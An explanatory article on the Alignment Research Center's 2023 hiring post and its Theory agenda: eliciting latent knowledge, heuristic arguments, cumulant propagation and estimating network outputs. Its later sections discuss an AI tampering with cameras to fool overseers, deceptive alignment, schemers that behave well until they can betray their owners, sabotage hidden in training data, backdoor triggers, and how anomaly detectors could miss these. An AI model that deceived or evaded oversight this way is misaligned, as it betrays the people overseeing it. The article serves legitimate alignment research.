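# ARC's 2023 post "ARC is hiring theoretical researchers" and its plan to explain neural networks with heuristic arguments

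## What the post said and how the team worked

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that act as people intend. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, founded it in April 2021. From 2022 ARC had two teams. The Evals team tested existing models, including GPT-4, for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves to other computers. It was originally called ARC Evals, according to *Paul Christiano*, METR's page about its former adviser, and became an independent organisation, METR, in December 2023. The Theory team, which stayed at ARC, looks for training methods that would keep working however capable AI systems become, and it works mostly on paper.

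On 12 June 2023 the Alignment Research Center published *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, a job advertisement for its Theory team that also summarized its research plan. ARC wanted mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists, including people who had never worked on alignment, because the research had by then led to concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. These arose from an older problem that ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it internally believes, even where people cannot check the answer.

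### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. An AI protects a diamond from thieves by operating a building full of sensors and actuators. The AI uses a predictor, a trained network that takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage would get a good rating.

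Many of the candidate actions are too complicated for a person to follow. Some would leave the diamond on its pedestal, but others would swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage would look just as good. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on that. A capable enough system might get round any number of cameras, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect against the guard is already in danger.

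The missing information is somewhere in the predictor's internal computation, because the predictor has to represent the tampering to predict correctly what a tampered camera will show. The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People can train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly on hard ones.

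Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of the situation into human terms. The human simulator outputs what a person watching the footage would conclude. On the easy cases the two give the same answers, so they have the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), and it is unclear which one training would produce. If the people labelling the examples make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes. The two differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

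### Rejecting ideas on paper

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejected the method because training might produce the human simulator, though nobody knows whether real training would. ARC writes on its theory page that it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down".

Christiano and colleagues described this way of working as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then argue that the situation is impossible, argue that training would still find the good reporter, or propose a new strategy. To win a round, the breaker needs a clear case in which a model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and internally represents the fact that makes the answer wrong.

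The breaker may choose a simple case. In most of the ELK report, the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues conceded that real neural networks are much messier. But they argued that nothing rules out a predictor that works this way, and that a strategy meant to succeed whatever the network has learned should not fail on such an easy case.

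They then played several rounds over the training data. The builder proposes adding examples in which a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and afterwards labels the footage. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the example wrong, as the builder intended. The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates an observer who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter fits the new data but still misses an attack that depends on physics no human knows.

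The builder next proposes using AI assistants to speed up human science, so that people come to understand such attacks and can label them. The breaker replies that networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to their internal numbers, and that this may pick up some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process people can follow. A future network that predicts how proteins fold might cost much less to train than one that also explains why they fold that way. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training the unsafe system, so it cannot count on science keeping up.

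In the worst case, people could not skip the science by adopting whatever model of the world predicts best, because that model would contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber" and they could label only the footage itself. The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the ELK report, identified this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty.

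Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data alone would not be enough, which seems right on their assumptions. If both reporters can be correct on every example that anyone is able to label, the only way to tell them apart is by how they arrive at their answers, and that requires knowing something about what happens inside the network.

A counterexample on paper doesn't show how often the failure would happen, and a strategy rejected this way might still work well on the networks that companies actually train. ARC acknowledges on its theory page that the approach may miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models, but says that it gets through many ideas quickly in exchange. The ELK report also argues that methods that work on human-level systems may stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find replacements. The report expressed hope for either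 significant progress towards a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard by the end of 2022.

### The plan in the 2023 post

By June 2023 the team had spent about a year on one approach to ELK, which ARC had set out in the paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* and summarized in the advertisement. Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe statements they cannot prove. ARC wanted to make that kind of reasoning precise and apply it to neural networks. The basic unit of this reasoning is the heuristic argument, which supports an estimate without proving it and can be overturned by further arguments. The presumption of independence is the rule of treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think they are related. If a failure needs three conditions, each with a one in a thousand chance, the rule gives a chance of one in a billion.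 The estimate goes up once someone notices that the conditions tend to occur together.

The post placed this idea in a small table next to two established approaches:

| | People can follow it | A computer can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Settled for good** | | Formal proof |
| **Open to revision** | Mechanistic interpretability | Formal heuristic argument |

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and later findings do not undo it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, into a program people can understand. Its results are provisional, and people have to judge them. ARC wanted explanations that a machine could check, like proofs, but that could still be revised, like interpretability findings.

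ARC described the work in two ways. The first was as an attempt to make interpretability formal. The field's central terms, such as "feature", had only informal definitions, and ARC thought that exact ones would clarify the field's goals and remove the need for a human (or a human-like system) in the loop. The second was as a way to catch failures on unfamiliar inputs. Given a heuristic argument that explains why a network does well on its training data, a developer could flag any new input on which the network's internal behaviour departs from that explanation. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It applies to the vault example, where a picture of a safe diamond might come from an actual diamond or from a doctored camera. Formal interpretability could succeed as science without giving the diamond's owner a way to detect the tampering.

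For applicants who wanted to know what the work was like, the post named three sample problems and graded them by how exact they were:

- Some problems about matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table of numbers, were pure mathematics. ARC warned that they were unusually difficult, self-contained and well-posed, and so better suited to prizes than to daily work.
- A blog post on finding gliders in the Game of Life stood for the informal end. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and gliders are small patterns that travel across it.
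- In between came the faults of cumulant propagation, ARC's method of passing summary statistics through a network layer by layer. ARC put a lot of its research in this middle ground.

Of the "concrete problems", only the matrix problems were ready for a mathematician to start on without further background. For the others, part of the job was still to work out the exact question.

### The working week and the hiring terms

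Christiano led the Theory team, which had two other permanent members, Mark Xu and Jacob Hilton, and between zero and three temporary ones. Researchers mostly worked alone, each breaking a problem into more manageable ones and checking in with an adviser about twice a week. ARC compared this to academic research in pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. The team also spent a good deal of time deciding what was worth working on, often at a weekly group meeting, and ARC wanted new people to join in those decisions. The team shared an office with other alignment groups, including Redwood Research.

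ARC gave applicants a three-hour take-home test of mathematics and computer science puzzles, a half-hour non-technical phone call and a one-day onsite interview. It asked for a strong theoretical background but did not require a research record. Most people would start as visiting researchers for one to three months, and ARC expected to invite about half of the visitors to stay. It could also hire people directly into full-time posts, but probably only those whose track record was easy to assess. Most salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000.

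One comment on the forum copy of the post questioned whether the Alignment Research Center's open problems were worth solving, and others asked practical questions. ARC replied that the test questions were generally easier than olympiad problems and within reach of graduates with a relevant background. It cared more about research ability, which it admitted was very hard to assess. Another reader asked how physics was relevant. ARC said its style of problem-solving seemed to be common in theoretical physics, and a few topics that had come up, such as Gaussian integrals, also appear in quantum field theory. Probability theory, computational complexity and discrete mathematics came up more often, but applicants didn't need much experience in them if they could learn what they needed as they went. ARC had no fixed number of positions, and applying early gave only a small advantage.

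ARC's previous hiring round was in December 2021, when it published *ARC is hiring!* alongside the ELK report. It then had two researchers, Christiano and Xu, and hoped to add one or two early in 2022. The salary range was the same as in 2023, and interns earned $15,000 a month. Applicants had a two-hour remote interview and a day onsite, with a longer trial where possible. The biggest difference was that in 2021 ARC looked above all for people who were excited about proposing algorithms and counterexamples like those in the ELK report. By 2023 it had settled on a strategy and needed people who could do the mathematics.

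### After the post

ARC stopped hiring in January 2024 and expected to start again in the second half of that year. Its leader, Christiano, then left for about two years. On 16 April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary named him Head of AI Safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher with a doctorate in set theory, ran ARC while Christiano was away. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, lists him as executive director.

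*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a blog post from December 2025, describes a two-week visit by a writer with a background in statistical physics. The invitation came from Mike Winer, a physicist with a post at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. ARC worked in Constellation, a shared office with about fifteen to twenty AI safety organisations. The visitor found that ARC ran much like a university computer science laboratory, with individual projects, regular meetings about whatever was holding people up, papers and talks. The visitor had always found ELK hard to turn into experiments, but called the problems on the whiteboard "astonishingly concrete". A typical day involved arguing with colleagues over some piece of combinatorics. The post is a guest's account and ends with an invitation to apply for a job, so it isn't evidence of whether the research was good. Its description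 of the daily routine closely matches what ARC had told applicants in 2023.

Christiano was back as executive director of the Alignment Research Center by September 2026, when its staff page listed him in that role. His announcement, *Returning to ARC* (2026), dates from July or later, since it alludes to an AI model hacking into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. Christiano planned to spend the next six months mainly on the same research agenda, finding mechanistic explanations for what neural networks do and using them to detect and correct misalignment. He kept one day a week for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute he had joined in 2024. In September he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

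The staff page listed five full-time researchers that month: Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Winer. Xu was no longer listed. By November 2026 ARC was taking visiting researchers all year round, usually for ten weeks, and still asking for a background in mathematics, physics or computer science. It had also begun collecting expressions of interest from engineers who would automate its research with AI, though it had no timetable for hiring any.

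## Estimating what a network does from its weights

Cumulant propagation has advanced the most of the problems that ARC offered applicants in 2023. By 2026, a version of it could estimate the average output of certain networks with far less computation than it would take to run them on enough inputs. The method depends on the presumption of independence, which number theorists used informally long before ARC tried to make it precise.

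### A best guess without a proof

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) introduced the idea with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. At the time, nobody had proved the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many such pairs. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)². The expected number of pairs up to N is then about N/(ln N)², which grows without limit as N increases, so the conjecture looks almost certainly true.

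The multiplication is the only step that isn't ordinary deduction, and it can go badly wrong. The same argument predicts infinitely many primes x for which x + 1 is also prime, but one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. For twin primes, the known connections matter less. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. With all the other known corrections, the estimate is about 30% above the naive one. Heuristic estimates are much easier to find than proofs because a proof would have to rule out every connection that nobody has noticed yet. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the problems. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they had no formal standard for what counted as convincing.

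A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and stays undecided unless the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues wanted a counterpart that always gives an answer. A heuristic estimator, G(X | π) in ARC's later notation, is an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π, and returns a best guess of X. They wanted it to have six properties:

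- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up: G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π).
- If someone can prove that X is at least zero, adding a suitable version of the proof to π keeps the estimate at or above zero.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
- If π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

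They knew of no estimator with all six. Their main open problem was whether any estimator can accept the arguments mathematicians find convincing without also accepting spurious ones. They proposed a test in which an informal argument that nobody expects to see overturned, such as the one about twin primes, should have a formal version that keeps the estimate close to the expected value, whatever misleading arguments an opponent adds.

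ARC did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1. If someone proves that A is +1, the best guess of A + B + C rises from 0 to 1. But if B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the correct proof has made the guess worse. An opponent could select such arguments on purpose, so an estimate is trustworthy only if nobody cherry-picked the arguments behind it.

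### Cumulant propagation

For a neural network, the quantity X might be the average output over random inputs. Cumulant propagation estimates this average by passing summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulant is the mean, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian (the bell curve), so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

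A network with two hidden neurons is enough to illustrate the steps. Its input x follows the standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1).

1. The two hidden neurons each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341.
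2. The sum h1 + h2 − 1 therefore has a mean of −0.202. If h1 and h2 are independent, their variances add up to 0.682.
3. Treating the sum as a Gaussian with that mean and variance gives an average output of 0.238.
4. But h1 and h2 are never positive at the same time, so they are not independent. Their covariance is −0.159. It enters the variance of the sum twice and reduces it to 0.363, and the estimate drops to 0.153.
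5. The true average is 0.167. The sum is not really Gaussian, because it can never fall below −1 and has a long tail on the right. The third cumulant measures this lopsidedness, and the simplest correction for it gives about 0.165. Higher cumulants must supply the rest.

Here the covariance acts as a heuristic argument because it describes a connection that changes the estimate when included. Christiano and colleagues give the general version in Appendix D of their paper, where π is a list of the cumulants to track and the method treats all the others as zero.

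That default also causes the flaw described in Appendix D. Cumulant propagation has five of the six properties but doesn't respect proofs, because it can return a negative estimate for a square. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z. If the method fills in zero, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. Tracking every covariance would also solve the problem for covariances, but the same problem occurs with higher cumulants, and the authors knew of no solution there that avoided an exponential slowdown. They rejected replacing each negative estimate with zero because this discards everything that went into the estimate. In a simple version of that fix, the estimate of a sum may also no longer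 equal the sum of the estimates.

ARC turned a simple case of this difficulty into its matrix completion contest in 2023. A table of covariances is valid, or "positive semidefinite", if it gives no combination of the variables a negative variance. ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions. Given m entries of an n × n table, including the diagonal, can an algorithm decide in time roughly proportional to n × m whether a valid way to fill in the rest exists? And given a matrix A and m entries of the product AAᵀ, can an algorithm find, equally fast, a valid table that agrees with those entries? Fast algorithms would have brought ARC close to an estimator that never returned a negative variance in this case. A proof that the task was too hard would also have won the prize. Nobody fully solved either problem, and according to ARC's *Matrix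 completion prize results* three entrants received $500 each for partial progress. In January 2024, Angell's *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* gave solutions whose running time grows polynomially with the precision required, where ARC had wanted logarithmic growth. By then Neyman had proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast estimator with the other desired properties can respect every proof that a quantity is non-negative for all inputs, and ARC was asking only for a non-negative estimate at a particular input, given a proof for that input.

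### Sampling as the standard to beat

After these setbacks ARC still had no test of whether an estimator was good enough. It adopted one in 2025, in ARC's *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well for the same computing cost. More exactly, for every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights a short explanation π, that together meet three conditions for any tolerance ε:

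- The estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

The explanation π may be about as long as the list of weights, so it could simply state the answer. To prevent this, ARC divides the network's input into two parts. The estimator has to average over one part while the other stays fixed, and the error condition applies on average over random choices of the fixed part. A more practical version of the principle also requires that an algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, using computation proportional to that used for training. ARC would consider it well worth doubling the computation to avoid a catastrophe.

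ARC thinks that an estimator given the right explanation of a circuit could match random sampling, though this is not obvious, because random samples are representative. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits. A naive estimate is that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, and the gap is too large to be chance. About 10,000 samples would reveal it. If the gap arises because parts of the circuit share inputs, the explanation can list those connections. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then the explanation need only identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations directly. If it has time to check only 512, it can guess half for the rest and still do slightly better than sampling. ARC's argument assumes that every such gap has a reason someone could write down, which ARC calls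 the no-coincidence principle.

The principle gave ARC a standard that it could apply by proof or by experiment, and that was tied to the practical aim of estimating how often a network would do something catastrophic. ARC also hopes that future methods able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained ones, because trained networks have more structure to exploit. The principle itself covers only matching sampling.

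The third condition is the weak one, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is that a mechanistic estimator must not assume that a network's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Suppose a crude argument gives 0 as a network's average output, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1. Unless π contained a reason for the other inputs to behave the same way, a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, changing the estimate only for the 100 inputs it tried.

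Banning randomness would not capture the rule. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a deterministic program can pick inputs that look random, and averaging over them would explain no more than ordinary sampling does. Mike Winer, in a 2026 post for ARC, added that a mechanistic method may choose at random which parts of a system to examine, as long as it doesn't treat them as typical of the rest. He acknowledged that ARC had no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC considers its researchers' judgments about particular algorithms firm enough to guide its work, but nobody can prove or refute the principle in general until someone defines the term.

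### Wide random networks

ARC first met the new standard on problems simpler than neural networks, such as estimating the volume of the region where many random half-spaces overlap. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then met it for neural networks for the first time by returning to cumulant propagation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Their algorithm takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over Gaussian inputs without running the network.

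Let n be the width, the number of neurons in each layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers as the width grows, for polynomial activation functions (so not yet for ReLU), and for squared errors no larger than about 1/n².

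Width helps because each neuron in a wide random network adds up many weakly related signals, and such sums are close to Gaussian. The two-neuron example above is too small to benefit from this. Tracking cumulants up to order K leaves a squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, so a wider network needs fewer orders for the same accuracy. The tables of higher cumulants are large, but Wu and colleagues found that from the third order on they could store the largest table in a factored form, which makes the calculation faster by a factor of n. With the full tables, the algorithm only matches sampling.

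Plain cumulant propagation would have failed even here. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so the error from truncating a formula shrinks too, but a neuron's own variance and the error in calculating it do not. Wu and colleagues therefore calculated terms with repeated neurons more exactly and, when K is odd, also tracked one extra number that summarizes part of the next order. Without both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the width increased. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which announced the results, attributes the discovery of these details to the decision to compete with sampling. That is some evidence that sampling was a useful benchmark, whether or not the general conjecture holds.

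The experiments used ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, and in some cases reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the computation. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000-fold. With eight hidden layers, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The advantage was even larger for rare outputs, the subject of ARC's work on low probability estimation.

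These comparisons count arithmetic operations, excluding redundant ones that Wu and colleagues' code performed but better code could avoid. In wall-clock time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling. ARC had made no serious attempt to optimize them for real hardware, and nobody has yet turned the result into a faster tool.

### Trained networks

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. The current algorithm has no such step, and it depends on the weights being random. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders would miss them. Wu and colleagues did use gradient descent on their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network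 of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

Winer wrote in his post that ARC's ideas about how to turn a network's structure into an explanation were half-baked. ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and he wrote that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, illustrates the difficulty. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters (learned numbers) and perform simple tasks. ARC worked mostly on recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and then output the position of the second-largest.

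The smallest of these networks that ARC describes reads two numbers and has 10 parameters. ARC divided the possible inputs into six regions, with the network computing a simple linear function in each, and deduced that the network should err about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the measured rate. Checking each region soon becomes impractical, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. For a network with 32 parameters and three inputs, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this second network.

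The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its 16 hidden neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent, and others compute the largest number with some other position left out. Using the same idea, ARC built a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy. But most of the remaining neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and its partial understanding did not yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models, including this one, a major research breakthrough. The random network with four hidden layers of width 256 has far more weights, 327,680, so the obstacle for ARC's methods is evidently what training does to the weights and not size alone.

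Estimation is also unsolved for random networks, because the methods break down as networks get deeper. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to find better methods. Contestants submit an algorithm that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average activations under Gaussian inputs. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, and the next round, Phase 1, raised the depth to 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* defines the score as the squared error at the final layer multiplied by the share of the computing budget that the algorithm uses, with a minimum share of a tenth. Lower scores are better, and predictions from an algorithm that goes over the budget are discarded.

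ARC allowed any method, including sampling, and encouraged contestants to use language models. It strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves understanding, with a preference for mechanistic methods.

At least two Phase 1 entrants instead ran each network on selected points on a sphere. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used the same evenly spread points for every network and reported a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling on 50 test networks. skibidi toilet (2026) described the other method in *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so an algorithm can account for the input's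 length exactly and average only over its direction. Both methods use this fact about the architecture, but they still rely on outputs for selected inputs and don't track cumulants through the layers. ARC's blog had not reported final results by late 2026, so it was still unclear whether a mechanistic method could beat these methods at this depth.

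## Using explanations to detect deception and rare failures

ARC wants AI systems to report what they know, and an accurate estimate of a network's average output would not make them do so. It therefore wants heuristic explanations, which are heuristic arguments that account for a behaviour of a neural network and are written in a formal language for machines to use. A developer could use one to check whether a new output came about in the usual way, or to estimate how often the network would do something disastrous.

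### Finding gliders

The informal sample problem in the 2023 post, finding gliders in the Game of Life, is a small version of the first use. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears every four steps one cell further right and one cell further down.

In this example, scientists don't know the rules of the Game of Life and can observe the grid only through two sensors, A and B, which are 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it looks like. They then train a network to generate realistic sensor readings, which it does by simulating the whole grid internally.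 The problem is to use the network's internals to tell whether a particular A-then-B signal came from a glider or a coincidence. The sensors stand for the cameras in the ELK example, and the glider stands for the diamond.

The presumption of independence gives the figure of 0.0001% and leaves the regularity unexplained. A better argument describes a mechanism in which the five cells of a glider sometimes appear on course for both sensors and nothing gets in the way. With very crude assumptions, this raises the estimate to about 0.004%, which is still less than half the true rate. To classify a new signal, a program checks inside the simulation whether the five cells appeared and the path stayed clear. The scientists could work out from this argument what a glider is, but the method doesn't require them to. ARC wanted the method to work on networks with trillions of parameters, where nobody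 could follow the explanation.

### Checking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022, describes the general method:

1. Developers collect trusted data, in which the cameras show the diamond and the diamond really is there.
2. They find an explanation, in terms of the network's weights and the inputs, of why the network so often predicts a picture of a safe diamond.
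3. When the network predicts such a picture for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation still accounts for it. If it doesn't, they reject the plan.

Suppose the explanation is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms has changed. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing inside the network, so it may flag an ordinary-looking input and pass a strange one.

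A real explanation would combine many mechanisms, and a little tampering might have slipped into the trusted data. Christiano therefore proposed a tolerance, ε, set higher than the share of trusted cases that could involve tampering. A developer may leave out any mechanisms as long as the rest account for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data. If at least one of these reduced explanations fails to account for a new output, the detector flags that output.

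For example, suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 95% of the trusted cases, that the AI stopped a thief in 4.99%, and that someone tampered with the cameras in 0.01%. Let ε be 0.1%, so an explanation must account for at least 99.9% of the cases. An explanation that leaves out tampering still accounts for 99.99%, so the detector flags a new case of tampering. One that leaves out stopped thieves accounts for only 95.01%, so the detector doesn't flag a new case in which the AI stops a thief.

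The method depends on what counts as a mechanism. Every new input has some property that was rare in the trusted data. If a developer could split an explanation on any such property and drop the rare part, the detector would flag every new input. ARC hoped to rule this out through the structure of its explanations, but had not shown how.

Christiano hoped the method would also catch deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal, and stops when it has the chance. During training, the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stayed fixed. After deployment, its answers would vary with its strategy. If the detector flagged the change, the developer could shut the model down and retrain it on that case. Christiano noted that this may be inadequate where even a brief shutdown would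 be catastrophic.

He suggested hidden backdoors as a test. An attacker trains a network to respond abnormally to a secret trigger, and a detector then has to recognize inputs containing the trigger. In a harder version, the detector's designer must commit to a method before the attacker chooses the backdoor.

Outside ARC, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on language models that other researchers had trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts. They trained the detectors on the models' internal features in one environment, then used them to flag cases in a second environment that differed substantially from those in the first. They tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models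 and tasks. Johnston and colleagues thought that such detectors might be useful in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes uses would probably need advances in both detection and evaluation. None of the detectors used a heuristic explanation, so the result is only indirect evidence about ARC's version.

### Harmless novelty and the schemer's usual reason

In the example above, the detector accepted the stopped thieves only because the trusted data contained enough of them. If the data had contained no robberies, the detector might have flagged a clever new defence as readily as tampering. Christiano raised this problem in 2022. A reader of his post, Vaniver, commented that important cases would probably typically involve wanting to do things for unusual reasons.

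*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a personal post by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a year and later joined the European AI Office, questions whether a detector could avoid false alarms. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but through physics that never appeared in the trusted data. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any detector could treat this case as normal and still flag tampering. He expected false alarms whenever a thief brought a slightly different drill, while his colleagues expected them only in more outlandish cases. He doubted the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

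ARC answered that a system limited to familiar mechanisms could still do things beyond human ability, and that for deceptive alignment it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations and have people look at them. Christiano's main hope was to use more than one sensor, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI fights off a thief, the diamond's presence causes both readings. If someone tampers with both sensors, the readings have separate causes. The detector would look for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately on the new input, and for the agreement between them on the trusted data. If the diamond was defended, any such explanation has to use the fact that the diamond is safe, so it also accounts for the agreement on the new input. If the sensors were tampered with, an explanation can account for each reading without accounting for their agreement,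 and the detector flags the case. Christiano thought this plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but mostly set it aside until the details of ARC's explanations were clearer.

The objection about deception is harder to answer. A schemer, a model that behaves well only to gain power later, always does whatever is most useful for that aim. Matolcsi argued that it is therefore still acting for its "usual reason" when it turns on its owners. Defining the usual reason narrowly would bring back the false alarms, while defining it broadly might miss the betrayal. The schemer might also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, so that the trusted data already contained the behaviour the detector was meant to flag. Christiano's reply would be that the same goal can work through different mechanisms in training and deployment. Matolcsi never understood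 why there had to be a usable distinction between those mechanisms.

To avoid arguing over what counts as an anomaly, ARC often considered a simpler problem that it called safe distillation. A slow, trusted model and a fast, untrusted one solve the same tasks, and an anomaly is any case where their answers differ. The detector has to find these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubted that even this was possible in the worst case. For example, a slow model that searches every possible continuation of a chess game and a fast neural network that plays well often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the network's activations to steps of the search. He therefore thought that having a trusted model defined the problem more clearly but didn't make it much easier to solve.

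### Half-finished tampering

By the time Matolcsi wrote, ARC also had a proposal for separating harmless novelty from tampering. The method is to delete some of the AI's planned actions and use the predictor to work out what the cameras would then show. If the AI is honestly guarding the diamond, an incomplete plan might lose it, but the camera feeds would still be consistent, whereas an incomplete plan to tamper might fake one feed and leave the other showing an empty pedestal. If any selection of actions produces such a contradiction, that would count as evidence of tampering.

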